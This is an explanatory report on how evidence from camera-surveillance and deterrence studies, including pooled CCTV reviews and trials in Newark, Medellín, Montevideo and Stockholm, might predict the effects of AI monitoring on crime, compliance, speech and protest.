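# What studies of camera surveillance and chilling effects predict about AI monitoring of populations

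## How cameras and monitoring software could change behaviour

Police forces, city councils, shops and employers have used video cameras for decades to watch places and the people in them, mostly to prevent crime and to help solve it afterwards. Companies now sell software that does much of the watching. It can pick out a face or a number plate, follow a person from one camera to the next, flag what that person does and store the result. Governments and employers can join those results to other records. No study has measured what this does to a whole society, so predictions rely on older evidence about street cameras, about people who learned that a government could read their communications, and about states that watch their citizens. How well that evidence applies to monitoring with artificial intelligence (AI) depends on which steps between a camera and a person's behaviour AI changes,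 and on whether any study has observed such a change.

### From closed-circuit television to AI monitoring

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) uses video cameras to show a place live, record it, or both. *Video Surveillance of Public Places* (Ratcliffe, 2006), a US Department of Justice guide for police, classifies systems by how people use the footage. Under active monitoring, someone who can call for a response watches the footage live. Passive cameras only record, and an officer replays the footage if somebody reports a crime. Many systems combine the two, with every camera recording while an operator looks from screen to screen. Both approaches need a person to look at the footage, and the United States had far too few people to watch its millions of cameras, according to Axios' *AI is "awakening" surveillance cameras* (2019).

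AI monitoring is software that identifies people, classifies what they do or say, and stores or acts on the result without a person watching each case. It usually identifies people by comparing their faces with a database, and Ratcliffe pointed out that face recognition has little value without one. Wood (2026), in *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition*, reported that the city's new cameras come with face recognition, and that a police representative said the department did not plan to use it.

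Software can also link sightings from different cameras into a record of a journey. *ReWorld-Track* (2026), a paper on tracking vehicles and pedestrians across cameras, includes a warning that a wrong match could harm an individual. American police already follow cars with licence-plate readers from Flock. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* quotes a police major as saying that officers tracked vehicles across a city and had teams in place before the suspects got out. The quotation comes from Flock's own website, so it shows the product at its best.

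Older video software recognised only the objects it was trained to recognise. Vision-language models, which combine image recognition with the general knowledge of a large language model, have no such fixed list. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Stanley (2025) writes that such a model might find a zebra without having seen a picture of one, because its general knowledge includes the fact that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. An operator can type a request in ordinary words, such as an alert for anyone behaving suspiciously. In July 2025 Stanley's employer, the ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union), reported that Flock was using AI to alert police to "suspicious" movement patterns. *Thinking with Cameras* (2026) describes a model that steers the cameras itself to get a better view of an event. Stanley also reports that one vision-language product gave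 a trade tester some very impressive results and some very bad ones.

The price of monitoring software matters as much as what it can do. Stanley put the cost of analysing video at roughly 10 cents an hour in 2025. At that rate, analysing the footage from a camera that runs day and night costs about $876 a year, while watching the same 8,760 hours would take more than four full-time workers.

The monitoring extends to text, speech and old records. Motorola sells police a product meant to merge emergency-call audio, body-camera footage, in-car footage and radio transcripts, according to ACLU's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026). *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) notes that the US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these records into a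 picture of anyone's life. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the department over that use. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (Guariglia, 2026), made on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes much the same point about intelligence agencies.

Scoring goes a step further by combining records of a person's behaviour into a rating or risk level that affects how others treat them. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, give China's Social Credit System as an example and argue more generally that AI sharply cuts the cost and labour of sustaining large-scale surveillance.

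### The chain from a camera to a penalty

Deterrence means people refraining from an act because they expect to be caught and punished. A camera leads to a penalty only if the act takes place in view, a person or a machine notices it and identifies who did it, somebody then responds, and the response ends in a penalty. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin treats the legal stages in the same way, describing the certainty of punishment as the chance of arrest, times the chance of prosecution after arrest, times the chance of conviction after prosecution, and so on.

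Because the chances multiply, one low chance keeps the overall chance low. This table uses invented figures to compare one offence under ordinary CCTV, under software that notices most of what is in view, and under the same software when it produces more alerts than the responders can handle.

| Chance that, given the step before, ... | Ordinary CCTV | Software notices | Software notices, responders swamped |
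|---|---|---|---|
| the act is in view | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| someone or something notices | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| the person is identified | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| somebody responds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| a penalty follows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Chance of a penalty** | **0.4%** | **6%** | **0.6%** |

Suppose monitoring software makes an offence sixteen times as likely to be noticed. If responders still answered one alert in two, the chance of a penalty would also rise sixteenfold. If they answered only one in twenty, the chance would be just 1.6 times what it was before the software. If they answered about 3% of alerts, offenders would face the same risk as before.

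False alarms, which are alerts about people or events the system is not looking for, are likely to swamp officers. In another invented example, 10,000 people pass a camera in a day and ten of them do what the software is meant to detect. If the software catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it sends out about 108 alerts, of which 100 are false. Officers who learn how many alerts are false will stop responding quickly.

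When monitoring software also imposes the penalty, such as an automatic fine or a deduction from a worker's pay, no one has to act on what it detects. Easier detection therefore probably changes behaviour more for rules that software can enforce by itself than for crimes like street robbery, where someone still has to find the robber.

The penalty that deters people need not come from a court. Nagin stresses that the evidence for the deterrent effect of certainty of punishment is almost entirely about the chance of arrest, and that a person can lose family approval, standing and work through an arrest alone. Arrest figures don't capture deterrence, because a patrol or camera that puts someone off a crime leaves no offence and so no arrest. Nagin therefore warns against judging deterrence by arrests per reported crime, a ratio close to the clearance rate, which is the share of reported crimes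 that police solve, usually by an arrest.

Cameras might also reduce crime in other ways. They can help police lock up a prolific offender, who then can't commit crimes on that street, even if the cameras deter no one else. They might signal investment in a neighbourhood and encourage residents to look out for one another, although Ratcliffe notes that they could equally mark the place as a bad one. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015), a summary for British police updated in 2021, lists seven such ways and notes that none had been empirically tested. It also reports a 13% fall in crime across 76 studies. Evaluators therefore have a fair idea of how much crime falls where cameras are installed, but very little direct evidence of why.

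### The risk people believe in

The table gives the actual chance of a penalty, but people act on the chance they believe in, which can be very different. A camera can deter only thieves who know about it, though it can still help to catch those who don't. Ratcliffe cites a survey in Glasgow which found that only 41% of the people interviewed knew about the 32 cameras in the city centre 15 months after they were installed.

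A mistaken belief that they are on camera can also deter people from crime, at least for a while. Ratcliffe describes a bus operator that fitted some buses with working cameras and others with dummies, after which crime fell even on buses that had neither. Criminologists call it a diffusion of benefits when a fall in crime extends to nearby places without cameras. The opposite worry is displacement, in which the unwanted behaviour moves to another place, time, method or channel.

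People's beliefs about punishment in general also match reality poorly. For *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005) telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States, asked how certain, severe and swift punishment was for homicide, robbery, assault and burglary, and compared the answers with official figures. Of 20 estimates of the link between actual and perceived punishment, 17 did not differ significantly from zero, two were positive and one was negative. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* (2022) reanalysed a sample of the same size and structure, correcting for the arbitrary way people put numbers on risk, and still found a mismatch. However, most of those respondents were presumably not considering committing a crime, and people who offend regularly have more reason and more chances to learn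 the odds.

This kind of learning can undo a deterrent. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, a review for a US defence project, describes a 1982 study in which a publicised crackdown on drunk driving reduced offences until drivers worked out that the real risk was still small. Offending then returned to its earlier level. Tyler also cites an estimate that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. If that estimate is right, the jump from 0.4% to 6% would have little or no effect unless people greatly overestimated their chance of being caught. Tyler says deterrence relies on such overestimates anyway.

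AI monitoring might differ from a crackdown, in which people's fear of being caught fades with experience. If software really did raise the odds of being caught, experience would confirm that fear, and the effect could last. This is an inference from how deterrence works, and it fails if nobody responds to the alerts.

### Four outcomes that need separate evidence

Less crime, more compliance, less lawful speech and less protest are separate possible effects of surveillance, though discussions often treat them as one. A finding about one is weak evidence about the others, because different people are making different decisions.

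Crime is the best-studied behaviour. Tyler reports that deterrence works for offences with an economic motive, such as burglary, but not for those committed in the heat of the moment. So even within crime, results for car theft do not apply to fights outside a bar.

Compliance means doing what a rule requires, whether or not one agrees with it. Surveillance can make people comply, but Tyler found that people obey more because they think an authority is legitimate than because they fear it. He argues that an authority relying on fear has to keep watching people indefinitely. In a study of employees by Tyler and Steven Blader, sanctions and rewards both affected rule-following, but job performance responded mainly to rewards. An employer who relies on sanctions could therefore improve attendance without much improving the work.

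A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they fear being watched or punished. Because these activities are lawful, a camera has no offence to catch, so the effect depends almost entirely on people's belief that they may be watched or punished. They also give up little in the moment. Someone who drops a web search or deletes a sentence may hardly miss it, whereas a burglar who stays at home forgoes the loot. A risk too small to deter a burglar could therefore plausibly be enough to stop someone searching or writing, and street-camera studies would miss this because they count crimes.

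Protest depends on numbers, so each person has to guess what the others will do, and fear can reinforce itself, as can anger. Tyler finds that calculations of cost and benefit do little to explain terrorism, that perceived injustice helps to radicalise people, and that restraint by the state reduces attacks. He concedes that this research is limited, and terrorists are a poor model for protesters, but the findings give a reason to expect that heavy monitoring could provoke some people while frightening others. Monitoring can also reduce protest without deterring anybody, if police use it to find the organisers and detain them the day before.

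### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

If a town puts cameras in its centre and thefts there fall from 200 a year to 160, the cameras may not have caused the whole drop. Crime varies with the seasons and with national trends, and councils that install cameras often add lighting or patrols in the same months. Councils also tend to act after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Crime figures can instead understate the cameras' effect, because cameras reveal offences that nobody used to report. Ratcliffe gives the example of Oslo's central station, where recorded drug offences rose after cameras arrived.

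The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that got a measure with the change in similar places that did not. Suppose thefts fell by 40 in a town centre with cameras, and from 200 to 170 over the same period in a comparable one without them. About 30 of the 40 would then have gone without the cameras, which would account for the other ten. In practice, the cause of a change can be hard to identify. Crime rose in seven of the 13 British camera schemes that Ratcliffe discusses, but the evaluators could not attribute the rise to the cameras, since wider trends and other local initiatives might explain it.

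Comparing an area that has cameras with one that doesn't assumes that crime would have followed the same trend in both without the cameras. Researchers can check this only for the years before installation. The comparison is also biased if the areas are so close that the cameras push crime into the comparison area or reduce crime there too. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by assigning cameras at random or by studying cases where the timing of installation had nothing to do with crime. Alexandrie's *Surveillance Cameras and Crime* reviewed just seven studies of these two kinds.

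Difference-in-differences studies need a comparison area without the measure, and an AI monitoring system that covers a whole country leaves none. Smaller trials could still show whether software changed a step that leads to a chilling effect and whether people then behaved differently, but researchers have to plan to record both. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, placed 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. Residents gave favourable opinions, but the experiment did not measure whether their behaviour changed. Fujii holds that approval counts as acceptance only if people also keep to their usual routes, reading, speech and public meetings, since those who see no way to avoid the cameras may be resigned to them. He expects little avoidance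 where operators properly control the use of the information, but says that this still needs testing.

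## What the pooled studies say about cameras and crime

Dozens of studies have compared places with and without cameras, and their results range from large falls in crime to significant increases. Since 2002, a small group of criminologists has pooled these studies in a series of meta-analyses, which are weighted averages that give more precise studies more influence. *Crime prevention effects of closed circuit television* (Welsh and Farrington, 2002) was an early one, produced for the British Home Office. British public bodies had by then spent an estimated £250 million or more on CCTV in ten years, and critics worried that the spending was based on a few apparent successes that nobody had checked against a comparison area.

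### From crime counts to a single figure

*Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime* (Welsh and Farrington, 2008) set inclusion rules that the later reviews kept. Cameras had to be the main measure in the scheme. Evaluators had to have counted crimes before and after installation, both in an area with cameras and in a reasonably comparable area without them, and each area needed at least 20 crimes before installation. The reviewers chose 20 because a change in a smaller count could mislead, and they conceded that 20 was probably still too low. They rejected 48 of the 92 evaluations they obtained, mostly because there was no comparison area. Many of the rejected evaluations had reported a fall in crime.

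For each study the reviewers calculate a relative effect size. Suppose crimes fall from 100 to 80 in the area with cameras and from 100 to 92 in the area without. The relative effect is (100 × 92) / (80 × 100) = 1.15. A value of 1 means that crime changed by the same proportion in both areas, and a value above 1 means that crime fell more, or rose less, in the area with cameras. Here the area with cameras had 13% fewer crimes than the 92 it would have had if it had followed the other area's trend. This is difference-in-differences done with ratios instead of subtraction, which lets reviewers pool results from places with very different crime counts, such as a car park and a city centre.

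The estimated effect of cameras on crime depends on the comparison area. In Burnley, in the north of England, crime fell by 28% in a year in the police beats with cameras. It fell by 1% in the neighbouring beats and rose by 10% in the rest of the police division. Crime in the beats with cameras therefore fell by 27% relative to the neighbouring beats and by 35% relative to the rest of the division. Welsh and Farrington thought the neighbouring beats were more comparable.

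Crime counts also vary when nothing has changed. The reviewers estimate the uncertainty of each result from the sum 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, where a, b, c and d are the four crime counts, and then widen it because crime varies more than chance alone would produce. For the example above, this gives a range from a 45% fall to a 38% rise. Even with 760 crimes in each area beforehand, roughly the average in their studies, the range would be from a 29% fall to a 6% rise. A typical evaluation on its own therefore can't reliably detect a 13% fall, which is the main reason for pooling. Each study's weight in the pool is the inverse of its uncertainty. Where results differ by more than chance can explain, the reviewers assume that cameras have different effects in different places and weight the studies more evenly.

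### The results of the 2019 review

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) is the most cited review. The Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention paid for the work and had already published it as a report, *CCTV and Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2018). The review covers 80 studies, 76 of which could be pooled. The schemes were followed for about 17 months on average. Crime fell by 13% in places with cameras relative to places without.

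The table gives the main results. The last column shows a change only where the result is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. The intervals come from *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023), an appraisal for the British charity Youth Endowment Fund.

| Group of studies | Studies | Relative effect (95% interval) | Change in crime |
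|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.22) | 13% fall |
| Car parks | 8 | 1.59 (1.05 to 2.39) | 37% fall |
| Drug crime | 6 | 1.25 (1.01 to 1.55) | 20% fall |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.34) | 14% fall |
| Property crime | 22 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) | 14% fall |
| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 (0.95 to 1.16) | not significant |
| Disorder | 5 | 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16) | not significant |
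| Cameras alone | 36 | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.18) | not significant |
| Cameras and one other measure | 26 | 1.08 (0.98 to 1.18) | not significant |
| Cameras and several other measures | 14 | 1.51 (1.22 to 1.88) | 34% fall |
| British schemes | 34 | 1.26 (1.12 to 1.41) | 21% fall |

Crime also fell by 12% in residential areas, across 16 studies. The 33 studies in town and city centres showed no significant effect overall; according to the College of Policing, seven of them reported falls and three reported rises. None of the four studies on public transport found a significant effect, but that is too few to settle the question.

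Gaffney and colleagues report a lower figure for the same evidence, a 10.1% fall in crime. They treat the overall 1.14 as an odds ratio, and converting that to a percentage requires a guess about how common crime is. Other guesses gave them falls of about 8% to 11%. Reading 1.14 directly is better, because Welsh and Farrington built the measure from plain counts of crimes. The direct reading gives a fall of slightly over 12%, which Piza and colleagues report as 13%.

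The null result for violence fits the idea from deterrence research that people in a rage do not weigh the odds of being caught. It could also partly reflect how crimes are reported and recorded. After Cambridge installed 30 cameras in its centre, police-recorded crime there fell by 14%, but it fell by 27% in a shopping area without cameras, so the pooled analysis counts the scheme as harmful. In interviews, however, the share of people who had been victims rose by three percentage points in both areas, from 26% to 29% and from 11% to 14%. Welsh and Farrington, who had worked on the Cambridge evaluation, concluded that the cameras may have had no effect on crime but led to more reporting or recording of it.

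A multi-site British study led by Sivarajasingam found that police recorded more violence after cameras were installed, while emergency departments treated fewer assault injuries than in the comparison areas. The researchers thought police were hearing about more fights and reaching them before anyone was badly hurt. If so, a pooled estimate based mostly on police figures would miss some of the benefit. AI monitoring could widen this gap between recorded and actual crime, since software that detects more offences will also lead to more being recorded.

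The town-centre result depends on how each study's results are combined. Where a study reported several types of crime, the main analysis averaged them. In SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018), a trade-press interview, Piza described a second analysis that used only the largest effect from each study and found a 17% fall in town-centre crime. Piza called this an upper bound and inferred that cameras work in town centres only when they achieve their maximum potential effect. That inference is generous to cameras, because even if they had no effect, the best of several noisy results from each study would usually show a fall in crime.

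The effects of camera schemes also vary widely. Gaffney and colleagues estimate that chance cannot explain 86% of the variation between the studies, so the interval of 1.07 to 1.22, which describes the average scheme, is a poor guide to the next one. If the 76 studies carried roughly equal weight, these figures imply that the true effect of most schemes lies between a halving of crime and a rise of about 50%. Two English residential schemes in the older pool show the spread. One, on the outskirts of a Midlands city, combined fixed cameras covering 68% of the area with other measures, and crime fell by 25%. The other moved its cameras around a southern borough, covered much less of it and added no other measures. Crime there rose by 25%, although that result narrowly missed significance.

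### Why the estimate fell from 16% to 13%

Ten years earlier, Welsh and Farrington (2009), in *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention*, had reported a larger effect. They reviewed 44 studies, pooled the 41 they could, and found that crime fell by 16% overall and by 51% in car parks. The 7% falls in town centres and in public housing were not statistically significant.

Most of the change comes from where the studies took place, so cameras had not necessarily become less effective in the meantime. Both pools contain 34 British evaluations, with the same numbers in town centres, car parks, housing and transport, so the later review seems to have added no British schemes. The number of studies from other countries rose from seven to 42. Britain's average relative effect barely moved, from 1.24 to 1.26, but its share of the pool fell from 83% to 45%. The seven foreign studies in the earlier pool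 had shown no benefit, with a relative effect of 0.97. If all studies carried equal weight, the 42 foreign studies in the later pool would average a fall in crime of only about 5%.

The car-park figure fell from 51% to 37% for a similar reason. The earlier pool had six car-park studies, all British, and the later one added two from elsewhere. By contrast, the 12% fall in residential areas emerged only in the later review, because the earlier pool had just two residential studies, with opposite results.

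The British average is therefore the wrong starting point for predictions about AI monitoring in another country, unless the system there resembles the British schemes. Those schemes shared several features besides cameras.

### What came with the cameras

All six British car-park schemes included other measures besides cameras. Coventry also improved lighting, did painting and put up fences. Hartlepool also introduced payment schemes, security staff and notices about the cameras. Over 24 months, thefts of cars fell by 59% in Hartlepool's covered car parks with cameras and by 16% in those without. But Nick Tilley, who evaluated the scheme, found that this advantage clearly shrank over time. Most evaluations in the pool would have ended before a similar loss of advantage appeared.

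In the later pool, 12 of the 14 schemes that combined cameras with several other measures were British. The large effects for car parks, Britain and combined measures therefore come partly from the same schemes, and their contributions cannot be separated in the pooled results. Where cameras were installed alone, crime fell by an estimated 8% or so, with a range from a 15% fall to a 1% rise. This is the closest pooled estimate of the effect of cameras themselves, and it narrowly misses statistical significance.

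The comparison between active monitoring and passive cameras matters most for AI. In the 54 studies with active monitoring, crime fell by 15%, a relative effect of 1.17. Passive cameras had no significant effect (1.02, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.08), and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. According to the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *CCTV surveillance found to be a key tool in crime prevention*, a summary of the review, passive systems had no significant effect in three separate analyses.

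This is what one would expect if cameras deter people mainly when someone can respond. However, some of the effect attributed to active monitoring may come from guards or lighting. British schemes did better than those elsewhere and more often included these measures, and the review identified no British evaluation of passive cameras. Of the 34 British schemes, 30 had active monitoring, and the evaluations of the other four did not specify the type.

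Active monitoring also covers very different arrangements. Martin Gill and Angela Spriggs studied 13 English schemes for the Home Office and found that many control rooms had no direct line to the police, so operators who saw a crime could only ring the emergency number, where their calls got no priority. The second edition of Ratcliffe's guide cites a 2020 analysis of the same 76 studies in which schemes run by security personnel produced the biggest reductions. The ability to act on an incident probably matters more than monitoring itself.

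Software could monitor, all day, cameras that now only record. If the whole gap between 1.02 for passive schemes and 1.17 for watched ones came from watching, and if software prompted the same response as a human operator, crime would fall by about 13% compared with leaving those cameras passive. The true figure could be lower, because the watched schemes had other advantages, or higher, because software can watch every screen at once and an operator cannot. The 2019 pool can't be used to tell which, since its studies end in 2017 and the schemes relied on people to watch. Cheap software would not transform the economics of a new scheme either. Gaffney and colleagues report that set-up accounted for most of the cost of the English schemes and that returns were low on average, partly because car theft, one of the crimes cameras reduce most, does little financial damage per offence.

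### Why the ratings disagree

The College of Policing rates the evidence that cameras reduce crime as "very strong", the highest rating on its page. It bases this rating on the team's methods. The team searched for studies transparently, used valid statistics, pooled only studies of comparable quality, and checked for displacement and for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. The College also rates the evidence on mechanism as "strong", but this can hardly mean that researchers know how cameras work, since nobody had tested the proposed explanations.

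The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) reached the opposite conclusion. Its 2022 report, *A summary report on evidence for effective Rule of Law*, describes a map of 118 systematic reviews, each with a traffic-light confidence rating. The review by Piza and colleagues and the 2009 review by Welsh and Farrington both have low-confidence ratings. The summary's examples of promising ways to cut crime, drawn from high-confidence reviews, do not include cameras.

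3ie gives no reasons for its rating, but Gaffney and colleagues also rated the 2019 review "low" and published their marks. They used a modified version of AMSTAR 2, a standard checklist for judging systematic reviews. The review passed on its research question and its search. It failed on five items: two people did not independently select the studies or extract the data, and the article does not describe each study, assess the risk of bias in each, or explain why results differ so much. 3ie may well have had similar objections.

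Two of the five failures are doubtful. Under the scoring guide, a review passes on bias if it discusses publication bias at all, and on differing results if it reports a statistic of how much they differ. By Gaffney and colleagues' account, the review does both. The remaining objections are mostly about what the team documented. Gaps in documentation make errors harder to catch, but they don't show that the 13% is wrong. Gaffney and colleagues still regarded the review as the best available evidence in June 2023.

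The studies themselves have a more serious problem, which a careful review cannot fix. Welsh and Farrington say the design is weakest when the areas compared are not alike and when cameras are installed after an unusually bad year. Few of the studies they reviewed tried to correct for the second weakness, and in 2008 they knew of no randomised experiment with CCTV. The 2019 pool includes some randomised studies, but Gaffney and colleagues point out that the review does not say how many of them contribute to each estimate. The College's rating of "very strong" is therefore too generous as a judgement about cause, while 3ie's rating of "low" could lead readers to dismiss a pattern that held as the evidence nearly doubled.

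### Reviews since 2019

*The internationalisation of cctv surveillance* (2022), by the same group of researchers, draws on 162 evaluations spanning nearly five decades. It reaches much the same conclusion as before, that cameras are associated with significant but modest reductions in crime and that the effect varies with the country and other circumstances. The paper also discusses what this record implies for emerging surveillance technologies, but evaluations of those technologies would be stronger evidence.

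The economist Mikael Priks reviewed research on police measures and cameras for the Swedish think tank SNS. According to SNS's *Economist* (2024), he judged that cameras seem useful in urban settings and complained that there are too few Swedish studies.

A separate review covers the effect of CCTV on fear of crime, and the *European Journal on Criminal Policy and Research* published a *Correction* to it in April 2026. Fear has to be studied separately because residents may feel safer under cameras that prevent no crime, or more anxious under cameras that work, and the crime counts in the pooled studies would not capture either feeling.

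## Trials and staged installations: does someone have to be watching?

In the pooled studies, cameras worked better when someone watched them, but the watched schemes also tended to have guards, fences or better lighting. To separate these influences, researchers need places that differ only in whether they have cameras, or in how closely someone watches the cameras. Randomised trials and natural experiments come closest to this. In a natural experiment, something unrelated to crime, such as how long a permit takes, decides which places get cameras first. If a city picks 500 sites and installs cameras in an arbitrary order over two years, the sites still waiting show roughly what would have happened at the others without cameras.

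### Newark's overloaded operators

Newark, New Jersey, began installing police cameras in 2007 and ended up with 146. Two operators watched them on each shift, or 73 cameras each. Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2014) report in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* that the operators detected about 27 incidents a week in the first 19 weeks and about two a week once the system reached full size. Arrests and other police actions that followed these detections fell from about nine a week to about one. Weekly detections fell by 36% to 47% with each new batch of cameras. In their first year, 74% of the cameras produced five detections or fewer.

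Besides having too many screens to watch, operators had to enter what they saw in the same queue as emergency calls, where the most urgent calls went first. Many told researchers that they routinely left incidents unreported, and one explained that by the time a car came the people involved would "be long gone". Piza and colleagues cite similar behaviour in Oslo, where operators stopped reporting street drug deals because the police were more interested in traffickers, and in Britain, where an operator ignored a shoplifter because he thought too few staff were on duty to respond. Slow responses therefore make a penalty less likely both because officers arrive too late and because operators stop reporting incidents to them.

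### The Newark trial

The researchers and the police designed a trial to remove both obstacles. They sorted 38 groups of neighbouring cameras into pairs with similar levels of violence, disorder and drug activity, and picked one group from each pair at random. The 19 chosen groups got an extra operator who watched only those cameras, and two patrol cars that answered that operator by radio without going through the queue. The other 19 groups kept the usual operators and queue. The trial ran from 8 pm to midnight, Wednesday to Saturday, for 11 weeks in the summer of 2011. The cars were unmarked, and between incidents they patrolled a zone that included both sets of cameras, so that the trial would not just measure the effect of extra police on the street.

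The new operator reported 74 incidents, compared with four in the same places in the same weeks a year earlier. Police acted on 64 of them and made 39 arrests. The table shows calls to the police during the trial's hours and the same hours a year earlier. The last column gives the difference, statistically adjusted for each area's size and earlier crime.

| Calls about | Areas with extra operator and cars | Comparison areas | Estimated effect |
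|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 40 before, 25 during | 21 before, 34 during | 48% lower |
| Disorder | 40 before, 45 during | 22 before, 48 during | 49% lower |
| Drug activity | 17 before, 41 during | 21 before, 44 during | not significant |

Violence fell in the trial areas, but disorder rose slightly. The 49% reflects disorder more than doubling in the comparison areas.

The trial was small. The researchers estimated that it had about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they accepted results at a 10% significance threshold instead of the usual 5%. The p-values for violence and disorder were about 0.05. But a significant effect in a trial this small is probably an overestimate, because only a large difference could have passed the threshold. The trial areas also began with almost twice as many calls about violence as the comparison areas. Areas that start with very different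 numbers tend to become more similar by chance, and the model may not have fully adjusted for this.

The effects were also weaker outside the trial's hours. Violence was 40% lower over whole days on which the trial ran and 22% lower over the full 11 weeks, though the 22% difference was not significant. Disorder was still 41% lower over the full 11 weeks. In the 11 weeks after the trial ended, neither violence nor disorder differed significantly between the two sets of areas. Violence during the former trial hours was still an estimated 50% lower, but there were so few calls that chance could explain the difference.

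The drug results are the hardest to fit with deterrence. Of the 74 incidents the operator reported, 55 involved drugs, so drug dealers faced by far the largest rise in the risk of being stopped. Yet calls about drugs rose as much in the trial areas as elsewhere. The researchers suggest that dealers could move a few steps out of a camera's view, and that stopping them may have prevented some of the violence and disorder that surround a drug market. If so, the trial could have reduced violence by interrupting street activity, even if people did not become more afraid of arrest. The researchers concluded that people had come to see punishment as more certain, but they inferred this from the number of detections and arrests and did not ask anyone on the street.

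The Newark trial tested close watching and quick response together. No area got only the operator or only the patrol cars, so the trial cannot show the effect of watching alone.

### Medellín: twice the cameras per operator

Medellín, in Colombia, did almost the reverse of Newark's trial, installing hundreds of new cameras without hiring anyone to watch them. In early 2013 officials chose 587 crime hot spots for cameras without ranking them. By April 2015 they had installed 448 cameras, in an order that depended on permits, trees and power connections. Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2020), in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, divided the surrounding areas into 22,571 squares, each 70 metres across. They compared squares within 120 metres of a working camera, about as far as an operator could see clearly, with squares more than 300 metres from one.

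Reported crime fell by 19% near the cameras, with property crime down 17% and violent crime down 26%. Total crime fell by 26% within 60 metres of them. The two sets of squares had followed similar trends before the cameras were installed. The effect grew over time, mainly because of property crime.

The number of operators stayed at twelve per shift, so the number of cameras per operator rose from 32 to 69. If operators watched one camera at a time and divided their time equally, each camera would have had 45 minutes of viewing a day before the expansion and 21 minutes afterwards. Arrests near the cameras did not clearly change. Gómez and colleagues also argue that police had little or no chance to use the footage in prosecutions within the two-year window. They conclude that the cameras worked by deterring offenders, not by helping police to lock them up.

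That conclusion is probably right, but the study does not show that watching and punishment didn't matter. A street that got its first camera went from being unwatched to being watched for a few minutes a day. The city kept footage for up to five years and gave it to investigators on request, so thieves had some reason to fear being recorded. And if arrests held steady while crime fell by a fifth, the chance of arrest for each crime may have risen. The result for violence is also less certain than the result for theft. Alexandrie, who reviewed a 2017 draft of the study, lists a 24% fall in total crime and no significant change in violent crime.

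Crime around the older cameras could help show whether someone has to be watching. Medellín already had 383 cameras before the expansion, which more than halved each one's share of the operators' time. If watching deters people, crime near those cameras should have risen.

### Montevideo and the Stockholm subway

Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, watched its cameras much more closely than Medellín did. Its monitoring centre had more than a hundred employees, and by the end of 2014 its cameras covered 277 street segments. Medellín had 36 operators across three shifts for 831 cameras. When officers in Montevideo saw a crime, they called a patrol, which police say arrived in about five minutes on average. *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime* (Munyo and Rossi, 2018) compared segments that had cameras with segments that got them later. Crime fell by 19%, starting the month after installation.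 Thefts and robberies, which mostly happen outdoors, fell by 22%. Assaults and domestic violence, which mostly happen indoors, did not change, as one would expect if the cameras had caused the drop.

Police also began patrolling the same areas continuously, so Munyo and Rossi present their estimate as the joint effect of cameras and police. They believe it reflects deterrence, but they had no data on arrests. By January 2016, 288 prosecutions had relied on the camera images. Montevideo combined visible cameras, close watching, quick response and some punishment, and crime fell about as much as it did in Medellín with far less watching. The cities differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that close watching adds less than one might expect.

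In Stockholm's subway, officers looked at the camera feeds only when they had a reason to. The transit authority installed cameras in the 100 stations between late 2006 and 2008, mainly to make passengers feel safer. The order of installation depended partly on how long each permit took, from 48 to 184 days. Three officers staffed a call centre at all times. When a passenger rang to report a crime, they could look through the cameras and direct guards to the scene. The centre existed before the cameras and took on no extra staff.

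Priks found in *The Effects of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* that crime at city-centre stations fell by about 25%, from about 11 crimes a month at each station to about eight. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was concentrated in planned crimes. Pickpocketing fell by about 23% and robbery by perhaps 60%, although Priks advises considerable caution about the robbery figure because robberies were so rare. Drug crime and assault did not change. Pickpockets often got only a fine, so the drop can't have come mainly from locking them up.

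The cameras had no effect at the 80 stations outside the centre, even though every station had the same kind of signs announcing them. If signs and cameras were enough to deter people everywhere, crime should have fallen there too. Priks offers two explanations but says he cannot choose between them. One is that organised gangs of pickpockets work mainly in the centre, so the outer stations had fewer people for cameras to deter. The other is that guards and police were closer to the central stations, so thieves there had less time to get away. The outer stations also recorded only about two crimes a month each, which left little to prevent.

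### Seven stronger studies

Alexandrie included the Stockholm study and earlier versions of the Medellín and Montevideo studies in his review of seven randomised or natural experiments. He left out the Newark trial because it randomised the police response at places that already had cameras. The other four studies had more mixed results. In a randomised trial at 25 American shops, thefts of shaving blades fell by 73%, but employees' errors in counting stock may explain why the effect was so large. After Swedish football stadiums installed cameras, incidents in which spectators threw objects onto the pitch fell by about 64%. In San Francisco, property crime fell by around 30% near cameras that nobody watched live, though the result was only weakly significant, and violent crime did not change.

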